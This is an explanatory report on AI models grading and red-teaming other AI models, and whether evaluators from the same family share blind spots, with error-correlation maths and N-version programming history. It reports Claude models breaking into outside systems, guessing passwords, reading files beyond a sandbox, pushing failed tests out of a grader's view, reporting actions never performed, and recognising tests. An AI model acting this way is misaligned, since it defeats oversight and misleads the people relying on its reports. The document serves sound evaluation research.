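# Independence of Safety Evaluation Models from Production Models, and Whether Redundancy Guards Against Shared Failures

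## How AI models are used to test other AI models

A safety evaluation tests how readily an AI model causes harm or helps someone else cause it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests before releasing a model to help decide whether it is ready and which safeguards to release with it. A claim that a model is safe is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out.

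Researchers can test a model by hand by thinking up a situation, building the files and tools it needs, running the model in it, reading what the model did and adding up the results. Increasingly they leave most of these steps to other AI models. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes models that grade other models as "the primary way to evaluate safety at scale." The testing model often comes from the same company as the model it tests. How much researchers can trust its verdict depends partly on what the two models have in common, which depends on how developers make them.

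### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece and can also run code or send emails when a developer connects it to software tools. Developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. In post-training, people or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make highly rated answers more likely.

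Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 outlines how the two models were trained. Anthropic trained them on pages from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models had generated. Crowd workers chose between answers, and post-training was meant to give the models the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution.

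A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. Partial overlap is harder to see. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that in some practice tasks the model faced a login screen, had no password and was rewarded for guessing one. The company then built a test from tasks without that flaw and ran it on production Claude models. A production model is one that customers or the developer's own staff use for ordinary work. Every one it tested went looking for credentials in 100% of the runs. A whole family can share this sort of habit, though the result does not prove that a Claude model would overlook such guessing when grading another Claude model.

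Developers also keep helpful-only models, which they never sell and which they train to follow instructions without the usual refusals, for use in testing. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign, the finished model refused the tasks, so the tests did not show what it could have done. The helpful-only version attempted them and fell well short of running an operation on its own. A helpful-only model can also serve as the tester, since an ordinary model may refuse to write the abusive requests that a test needs.

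### Why developers use models as testers

The most obvious reason to use AI models to test other AI models is the volume of material to review. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, because a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet. To look for other cases, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (a transcript is the full record of a run, including the messages, the actions and usually the model's written reasoning). A first scan for signs of internet access left 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 380 years. Five minutes is an optimistic estimate, since the runs behind the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Outside testers work at a similar scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws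 on 8.5 million conversations in which someone tried to make a model misbehave.

Releases also come quickly. Anthropic made four in five months, each needing its own tests. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the first on 9 June, Opus 5 followed on 24 July and the 5.1 models on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the fourth on 9 November. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks.

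Only a small number of specialists can judge some questions, such as whether an answer about a pathogen would really help someone make a weapon, and their time is limited. Models cannot necessarily judge these questions in their place. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. They were better at spotting explicit harm such as violence, which most people can recognise themselves.

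### One test from start to finish

Much of this work runs on Petri, a free tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has since handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. A Petri test has three roles. The target is the model being tested for safety. The red-team model, called the auditor in Petri and also the investigator by Anthropic, plays out a scenario designed to draw bad behaviour from the target. The judge then reads and scores the transcript. An evaluator model is any model used to test a target, including red-team models and judges.

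In a hypothetical case, a medical wholesaler uses an AI agent to release vaccine shipments. Before each release, the agent must open the temperature log and confirm that the vaccine stayed cold. A researcher wants to know whether the target model, given that job, would release a shipment and record a check it never made if the log were missing and time were short.

The researcher describes the situation to be tested in a few sentences of ordinary English, called a seed instruction in Petri. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 ready-made seeds. A miss is a safety failure that the evaluation passes as safe, and the earliest kind occurs at this stage, when nobody thinks of the situation that would expose the failure. If every seed concerns weapons or theft, the evaluation doesn't test whether the model fakes routine checks, and the final scores don't show the gap. Anthropic's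 cybersecurity incidents were partly misses of this kind. Its pre-release audits gave no warning, and the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its stated limits.

The red-team model then makes up a company, a manager and a set of tools. It writes everything the target will see, including the text returned when the target tries to open a file. For example, the log returns an error for one shipment, and the manager mentions that the truck leaves in twenty minutes. If the target does something unexpected, the red-team model can improvise, or roll the conversation back and try another approach.

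Clumsily written tests can miss bad behavior at this step. If the manager in a test writes "skip the check and fake the record," the target will probably refuse and pass, even if it would have faked the record unasked. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In ordinary Petri audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harm tended to be stated openly and the model tended to refuse. When the audits were made more realistic, with the harm embedded in routine work, the same model went along more often, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. In long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed.

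Suppose the target gets the error, tries once more, releases the shipment and writes "temperature log verified." This is the failure the researcher was looking for, and it would have stayed hidden if the target had recognised the test and behaved better than it does in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how recognisable their audits were by showing the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time. The researchers' best general method raised those figures only to 26% and 7%.

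A model that recognises it is being tested may or may not change its behaviour. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge working from readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices became safer, or by how much.

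The judge then scores the transcript. In Petri, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for each of several qualities, including deception. The judge might read the closing note without comparing it with the error message forty lines earlier. Or it might notice the mismatch but treat it as a clerical error, even though the researcher's instructions count any unchecked release as a failure. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 models as judges and found them generally unlikely to change an assessment when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. A target can also influence a judge's assessment, though not necessarily on purpose. When Anthropic ran newly built monitors on the worst of its cybersecurity incidents, one type would have missed it because the target's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. A different set of monitors,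 which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

Judges also make the opposite error, a false alarm, in which they score safe behaviour as unsafe. This would have happened if the target had refused to release the shipment and explained why faked logs are dangerous, and the judge had flagged the transcript because it discussed faking logs. In some published checks, false alarms are far more common than misses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a Claude judge with human labels on 855 pairs of responses and, for agents with a memory, counted 112 false alarms and 2 misses. *SARSteer* (2025) reports 43 false alarms and 3 misses in 500 responses. In all 43 false alarms, the response was a clear refusal followed by harmless discussion of the same topic.

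*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI judges did only slightly better than chance on 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial testing. In this testing, attackers alter their prompts to get past a model's refusals, and the responses often come out distorted too. Some of the judges' errors were missed harmful responses, which made a model look more robust than it was. This suggests that judges do not reliably err on the side of caution with the hardest material.

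Counting misses is itself awkward, because someone has to know the right answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse right after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the yardstick was another model. Harm that both overlooked appears in neither figure. (The method did uncover large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so the extra look was worth having.)

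After the judge has scored the transcripts, Petri shows the most worrying ones to people. This works well against false alarms, which readers can discard, but it doesn't help them find cases the judge missed. Suppose the vaccine test runs 10,000 times and the target fakes the record in 50 of them. The judge catches 40 and raises 100 false alarms. Staff read the 140 flagged transcripts, confirm the 40 fakes and discard the rest. The other 10 fakes are among the 9,860 unflagged transcripts, which nobody has a reason to open. If staff read 100 of those at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one fake. They would have to read around 660 for a 50% chance.

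Checks on the judge can miss cases in the same way. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose their judge by comparing candidates with human labels on 65 transcripts, but all 65 had already been flagged for signs of test awareness, so the set could not include anything the flagging had missed. Anthropic's first AI-run search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch that included a fourth break-in. The company came across the batch while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator.

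Finally, the number of confirmed fakes goes to whoever decides whether to release the model. Suppose the previous model had 60 in the same test and the new one has 40. The developer may call the new model safer, but Anthropic says that when it uses the word, it means only that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The count could also have dropped if the new model faked just as many records but wrote them more convincingly.

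### When the tester has the same blind spot

The misses described so far were separate accidents, but misses can also share a cause. Suppose the people who rated answers for this model family liked neat closing reports and rarely checked them against the logs. The target would learn to write such reports, a judge from the same family might learn to accept them, and a red-team model from that family might not follow up on a missing log. All three would then fail for the same reason, and every transcript would be marked clean. When the tester shares the target's blind spot, a clean result is weak evidence of safety, and another thousand runs with the same models would add almost nothing.

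This risk does not always materialise, even when the tester and target are the same model. Anthropic took the tool outputs from its worst incident and showed them one at a time, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during its task. However, in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that evaluation by models can add uncertainty of its own when nobody checks it against human judgement or the facts of the task.

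Developers can take three precautions against this problem. They can keep evaluator models separate from production models, so that the tester shares less with the model it tests. They can change their red-team models occasionally, so that one tester's gaps do not become permanent. They can also have people keep some records and make some judgements without AI writing, filtering or altering them.

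## What keeps an evaluator separate from the model it tests

An evaluator model can be separate from its target in use, meaning that no customer or employee relies on it for ordinary work, or in origin, meaning that it learned from different data, by different methods or from different people. An evaluator that is separate in use may still have learned nearly everything from the same material as its target. Separation in origin is therefore more important for avoiding shared blind spots, and it is a matter of degree.

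### Degrees of separation

The least separate evaluator is a fresh copy of the target, with the same weights but a different prompt. That can be enough when the failure grew out of the conversation. A target that has spent ten hours treating a network as simulated carries that assumption into its next step, whereas a fresh copy starts without it. This probably explains why fresh copies of Mythos 5 did better on the evidence from Anthropic's worst cybersecurity incident. But a copy can't correct a failure that comes from the weights, so if training taught the target in the vaccine example to accept a tidy closing note, the copy will accept it too.

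A fresh copy of a model can also lose its independence by reading an earlier review. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. For recent cards, it has asked a Claude model to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. While preparing the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that this reviewer came across Claude's review for the Opus 4.7 card and by default wrote a very similar one. The company had to tell it to avoid earlier reviews.

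An evaluator can be another version of the target model, such as an earlier training snapshot or a helpful-only variant. Such a version shares the target's base model and most of its post-training. If the last part of post-training taught the target to fake routine checks, an earlier snapshot would not have learned to do this and might flag it. But the two models would still share anything they learned before their training diverged.

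An evaluator can come from a different generation, meaning an earlier or later model from the same developer, as when Opus 4.7 tests Opus 4.8. If a new training run introduces a fault that the older model lacks, the older model may flag the resulting behaviour as unusual. But developers reuse a lot from one generation to the next. Anthropic describes the training of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.8 in almost the same words, including the web crawler, the synthetic data from unnamed other models and the constitution that guided post-training. Faults can also carry over. An outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the isolated computer in which a test runs. The tester then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test.

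Using an older model as the evaluator has another drawback. It is usually weaker, so it can miss problems even though it is separate from the new model. Before Anthropic trains a model on new practice tasks, it has existing models look for ways to cheat at them. These checks missed the login-screen tasks that rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords. Anthropic says such lapses happened because the older models could not find some of the cheats and because nobody had rechecked old tasks after the checking improved. People reading transcripts noticed the problem, and a full review then found that around half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Weaker models did find more of the cheats once Anthropic gave them much more computing time and better instructions.

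An evaluator built on a different base model from the target's has been pretrained separately, so it could have knowledge the target lacks. If the target's pretraining documents contained little about vaccine storage, the evaluator might still know that a shipment with an unreadable log should be held. A different base would not correct a bias that both models learned from the same raters in post-training, such as a preference for neat reports. Outsiders often can't check whether two models have different bases. In its account of training Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic calls the model an upgrade on Opus 4.7 but does not specify whether the two share a base.

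A model from another developer differs from the target in its base model, its raters and its maker's idea of good behaviour, so it has the best chance of catching a mistake peculiar to one company. The two models still overlap, because developers train on much the same public internet text, some of which probably came from each other's models. Testers can also lose the advantage by reusing the old scenarios and scoring instructions with the new evaluator.

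Some failures don't depend on where the evaluator came from. Anthropic describes a session in which an AI grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the record and sent Opus 4.8 back to work whenever tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and concluded that the grader was wrong about some of the failing tests. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and began producing enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes. This would work on a grader from any developer, because the grader could no longer see the failures. Showing the grader the whole record would fix this.

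Changing the evaluator may also not make tests more realistic. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished Anthropic's fully simulated test sessions from real ones, which the company attributes to subtle clues in machine-written text. A red-team model from another developer would probably leave its own clues.

### Who tests whom in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's broadest test of a new model's conduct is its automated behavioural audit, which works much like the Petri test of the vaccine agent, but on a larger scale. The company keeps a list of scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and an investigator, or red-team model, plays out each one. The investigator can write earlier turns as the target to see whether the target continues the same way. Because it can rewind or start over repeatedly, one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge then scores the target on several dozen qualities.

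The investigator also has a fixed library on AI safety, the AI industry, recent news and how Anthropic's staff use Claude. It can give the target real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code. For the Opus 4.8 audit, Anthropic added 23 scenarios that continue real internal sessions. An automated screen picked these sessions because they offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company and its safety work.

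Parts of this design keep the evaluation separate from the target, whichever models are used. People write most of the scenarios, so the test can include situations that no Claude model would think of. Anthropic also avoids reusing the tools, prompts and detailed scenario designs from training, so a target is less likely to pass just because it was trained on similar material.

The evaluator models all belong to the Claude family. The table compares the set-ups in the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 and the Mythos 5.1 card of September 2026.

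| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | about 1,300 | about 2,100 |
| Sessions per target | about 2,600 | about 4,100 |
| Investigators | Mythos Preview and helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Judge | both investigators | Mythos 5 |
| Main reader of training transcripts | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| Reviewer of the draft assessment | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

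In May, each investigator worked through all roughly 1,300 scenarios. Anthropic included the helpful-only Opus 4.7 because it expected that model to be especially good at drawing out misuse. Anthropic's description of the audit refers to an unnamed "separate judge model", but according to its chart captions, both investigator models scored the sessions. The same models therefore seem to have served as both investigators and judges.

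By September the evaluators had become more similar to each other. The two investigators and the judge were now all versions of Mythos 5, and the judge was the same model as one of the investigators, with a different prompt. They were still about one generation apart from the target model.

Anthropic also reports audit scores for older models, and in those comparisons the evaluator can be the same model as the one being tested. In May, both investigators tested every model in the comparison, including Mythos Preview, which was apparently its own investigator in half of its sessions. If the judge in September was the same for every model, Mythos 5 graded its own transcripts. It rated them worse than those of Mythos 5.1, so it wasn't simply favouring itself, but it could still have missed the same problems in both sets.

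Anthropic advises reading the September scores mainly as comparisons between models. The judge scores nearly every session on every quality, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda, and the averages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. Comparison still works if the judge makes some kinds of error, such as being equally harsh on every model. But it can't reveal failures the judge doesn't detect. Suppose the old model fakes 40 records in 10,000 runs and the new one fakes 400. A judge that accepts tidy closing notes passes both as clean and misses the tenfold increase.

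Anthropic's check for test awareness works differently from the main audit. As cheema describes it, an investigator with tools for reading the target's internal activity goes through each transcript, and a judge then scores the readings. This check gave the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 and a figure of 35% for Mythos 5.1. The target did not produce this evidence for anyone to read, so it is harder for a persuasive closing note to mislead the judge. But a model still has to interpret the readings, and it could share the target's assumptions about what counts as a problem.

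### Earlier models as readers of training transcripts

An audit covers invented situations. Developers can also look for early signs of trouble in training, which produces far more material because the model attempts a huge number of practice tasks. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts. Tools running on Opus 4.7 summarised them in stages and rated every summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

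The screening found that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. An earlier Claude model can evidently help expose a fault in its successor. The summary is the weak point, because if Opus 4.7 had condensed the vaccine episode to "checked the temperature log and released the shipment," the rating would have been low and researchers would have had little reason to open the original.

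When Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 took over much of this work. In one check, it looked for episodes in which a model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task and was rewarded for it. Anthropic reports a rate of about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models going back to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 graded all of these models, which makes the figures easier to compare but also means that it graded its own training.

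The lower figure could mean that Mythos 5.1 cheats less. But an older judge such as Opus 4.8 would report the same drop if the newer model had found cheats that the judge could not recognise, much as the older checkers had overlooked faults in the practice tasks. Opus 4.8 could recognise at least some cheating, because it flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models.

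### Whether any evaluator stays out of production

In its accounts of the two audits, Anthropic names no model that it keeps permanently and solely for testing. Mythos Preview was not open to the general public in May, but Anthropic's staff and a group of organisations defending important software used it. Mythos 5, the judge in September, is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June. When a safeguard blocks Fable 5.1 from answering a customer's cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

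The helpful-only variants are therefore the only evaluators in these audits that Anthropic had not put into production. Its documented practice is to use both earlier production models and unreleased variants of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may choose their evaluators quite differently.

If a developer kept a model solely for testing, outsiders could not learn its weaknesses by using it as customers, and its writing would not spread across the web, where the next target might pick it up in pretraining. If the developer also left the model unchanged, the scores it gave would be easier to compare from one release to the next. But with new models arriving every few months, an unchanged evaluator would soon face targets much more capable than itself. And if the developer had built it from the same data and methods as its other models, keeping it off the market would not remove the blind spots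 it shared with them.

The helpful-only model is hard to classify under any rule that separates evaluators from production models. No customer uses it, so a rule based only on use would count it as separate, but it shares its base model and most of its post-training with the finished version. Anthropic describes the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 as a variant "with reduced harmlessness training," which suggests that the difference is narrow.

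How useful that difference is depends on the failure being tested. A helpful-only model helps when a test needs abusive requests that the finished model might refuse to write. It offers no advantage for a scenario like a missing temperature log, which an ordinary model has no reason to refuse to write, and it is about as likely as the finished model to accept a tidy note. It could even be a worse judge of harm, because it has had less training on the subject. This is a reason for some caution about the May audit, in which the helpful-only Opus 4.7 seems to have scored sessions as well as run them.

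In both audits, the helpful-only investigator also came from an earlier generation than the new target. This added some separation, but it would have added just as much if the investigator had been on sale. Under a rule based only on whether a model is in commercial use, the helpful-only Opus 4.7 would count as more separate from Opus 4.8 than a competitor's best-selling model, even though the competitor's model is less likely to share Opus 4.8's blind spots.

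### Agreement within one family

In the Opus 4.8 assessment, Opus 4.7 screened its successor's training, investigated it in helpful-only form, and scored how well it followed Claude's constitution. A published objection is that models from one family and one training process tend to reason alike, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions and reveal little about whether the verdict is right. This is a reason to put less confidence in the verdict than the number of checks would otherwise justify, but it is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

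Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection. It acknowledged in the card that the constitution scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and it cited a test of whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's. But a judge can miss a faked check regardless of whose name is on the transcript, so a test of labels does not answer the objection.

A somewhat better reply is that, according to Anthropic, the two investigators generally agreed, and switching between them never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This helps guard against a quirk of one investigator reversing the ranking. But the criterion is weak, because a significant difference could disappear under the other investigator and still pass. The investigators would also agree if both had overlooked faked temperature checks, so their agreement doesn't show that there were none.

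Claude models do sometimes criticise this work when they review the draft cards. In May, Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal. In September, Mythos 5 objected that the list of the audit's blind spots left out some gaps that staff had already identified. In both cases, though, the reviewer could read Anthropic's internal messages and find problems that people had already raised there. The reviews are therefore a reasonable check on whether the card is candid, but a much poorer check on whether staff and models had all missed the same thing.

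Anthropic's published list of seven blind spots includes very long tasks, scenarios with several AI agents, and languages other than English. Anthropic doesn't claim the list is complete, but it leaves out the use of evaluators from the target's own family. Mythos 5's review doesn't mention this either. In the review, Mythos 5 described itself as "a different model from the ones this system card evaluates" and did not mention that it had also served as an investigator and the judge in the audit.

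Anthropic was more cautious about a test of harmful influence campaigns in which Claude models played the audience. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the scores were near the test's maximum and partly because success with simulated people may not carry over to real ones. A similar doubt applies to a Claude judge, since a careful pharmacist might not approve a closing note that the judge approves.

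Anthropic concedes that an outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox, which Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. Shared training may not have caused the miss. The behaviour appeared in one of thousands of trials, in an environment the tester had built, so an investigator that never worked in that environment had little chance of seeing it. To tell a shared blind spot from a gap in coverage, a developer would have to give the same transcripts to judges from inside and outside the model's family, then have people check the cases where the judges disagree and a sample of those that every judge passed.

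## What independence means and what shared errors cost

A developer that doubts one judge can add a second, which helps to the extent that the second catches failures the first misses. Calling the two judges independent, as people often do, doesn't settle whether it will, because the word has several meanings and only one of them is about whether the judges miss different failures.

### Three senses of independence

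Two evaluators are statistically independent if learning that one has missed a failure doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it too. They may still miss some of the same failures, but no more often than chance would produce. Evaluators are independent in origin if different people built them, from different data or by different methods. They are independent in interest if whoever runs them gains nothing from a clean result.

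In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on backup software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain that writers use the word "independence" too freely. They point out that only its statistical sense has a formal definition.

Independence of interest does not guarantee statistical independence. Suppose a charity with no ties to the developer audits the vaccine agent, but uses the same Claude judge with the same scoring instructions, and that judge accepts tidy closing notes at face value. The charity's audit will be honest, but it will repeat most of the developer's misses. Having no stake in the result protects instead against someone choosing an easy test or burying a bad score.

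Graders built by unrelated companies can still make the same errors. Opus 4.8 could have hidden its failed tests from two such graders if both read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record.

A shared origin also does not always produce shared errors. If a model misses a certain kind of failure in one run out of ten purely because of randomness in how it generates text, two copies of it will both miss a given case only about one time in a hundred. Origin is a clue to whether errors coincide, but evaluators have to check by comparing the errors themselves on transcripts that contain real failures. Two good judges agree on most transcripts because both are right, so evaluators can learn little about the judges' misses from a high rate of agreement.

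### What two evaluators miss together

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of real failures that two evaluators miss. The chance that both miss the same failure is

p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is the overlap expected from chance alone, and the rest is the extra overlap. The error correlation, φ (phi), is 0 when misses coincide no more than chance predicts and 1 when the evaluators always miss together. Multiplying φ by the square root converts it into a probability. The square root is the product of the two evaluators' standard deviations, with each result scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Littlewood and colleagues give the same sum for two computer programs but write the extra overlap as a covariance.

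The table shows the formula's results for two judges that each miss 10% of real failures. The value of 0.39 is the average Kohli (2026) measured between AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

| Error correlation φ | Both miss | Missed by both, out of 1,000 real failures | Chance that one judge misses what the other missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.39 | about 4.5% | 45 | 45% |
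| 0.44 | about 5% | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

One judge alone would miss 100 of the 1,000 failures. With φ at 0.39, a second judge would catch 55 of those, so it is well worth adding. But a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would think both judges missed 10 failures, when they actually missed 45.

The error in that multiplication grows as the judges improve. If each misses one failure in a thousand, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of one in a million, but at φ = 0.39 the true rate is about 390 in a million. When two judges have equal miss rates, adding the second cuts misses by a factor of at most 1/φ, or about 2.6 here, however good both are.

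Misses can also coincide less often than chance predicts, which makes φ negative, but this helps little. If each judge misses 10% of failures, φ can fall only to about −0.11, where the judges never miss the same failure. Together they then catch 10 more failures per 1,000 than independent judges would, whereas perfectly correlated judges catch 90 fewer.

A low φ can be misleading when one judge is much better than the other. Suppose the weaker judge misses 10% of failures, including the 1% that the better judge misses. The weaker judge is then useless as a backup, yet φ is only about 0.30. A developer who reports φ should therefore also report the joint miss rate.

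### How many evaluators a panel is worth

For larger panels, Kohli borrows a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten people on one street yields less information than interviewing ten people across a country. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of evaluators is

k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

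The formula compares variances, meaning how much errors make the average vote fluctuate from case to case. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but averaging correlated votes divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives. At φ = 0.39, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, five to about 1.9, nine to 2.2 and a hundred to 2.5. The ceiling is 1/φ, or about 2.6, because once there are many judges, each extra one increases the top and bottom of the fraction by nearly the same proportion.

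The effective number describes an average vote, not the chance that every judge misses. If two judges each miss 10% of cases and are worth 1.44 independent judges, they both miss 4.5% of the time, not the 3.6% you would get by raising 0.1 to the power of 1.44. The formula for the effective number also treats all pairs as roughly equally correlated, so it suits a panel of similar judges better than one with eight Claude models and one judge from outside that family.

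Ignoring the correlation between judges can do more harm than just wasting money on extra ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a rule that combines votes as if the judges were independent can keep getting a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. This happens when the judges sometimes shift together towards the wrong answer and the rule counts their agreement as separate pieces of evidence.

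### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers ran into this problem decades before anyone used AI judges. A spare copy of a program doesn't protect against bugs the way a spare chip protects against burnout, because the copy has the same bugs. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

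Some transport systems used a two-program version of the idea. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. But comparing outputs exposes an error only if the programs disagree. Two earlier experiments had assumed that matching answers were correct, so they could have overlooked any mistake that both programs made.

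That criticism comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which put the assumption to a proper test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random cases. The sets differed so that this entry test wouldn't filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared every output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

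Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. That is about 100 standard deviations from the expected number, too far to be explained by chance.

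Physical distance between the programmers didn't help much. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which are some 3,000 miles apart. One such fault arose when programmers had to test whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them. They remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Even so, φ for that pair is only about 0.4.

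Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of them failed together on only eight cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process and were poorly tested. They argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the trial. They also had a competing result from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams wrote flight-control software. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

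Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. In their own data, programs with quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had failed on the same inputs. The UCLA group had not published the figures needed to check for this. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, ran the statistical test and also rejected independence.

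Knight and Leveson have the better argument here, and it also applies to AI judges. Two judges can pass the same bad transcript for different reasons, one because it relies on the closing note and the other because it fails to keep track of a long record. A developer looking for a common flaw in the judges' training would find none, even though both judges missed the same failure.

The critics had stronger evidence for their view that the amount of overlap depends on the project. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* examined another set of 20 programs and found that fewer than 12% of 61 faults showed any positive correlation. Most of those were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing, although some shared faults appeared in as many as 14 programs. Knight and Leveson had themselves cautioned that their result might not extend beyond the one program they studied.

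They had also never claimed that backups were useless. When they combined their programs into groups of three with majority voting, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million cases to about 40. But Littlewood and colleagues warn against relying on the average, since some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. Working from the original specification, 23 models from several developers each wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about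 two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

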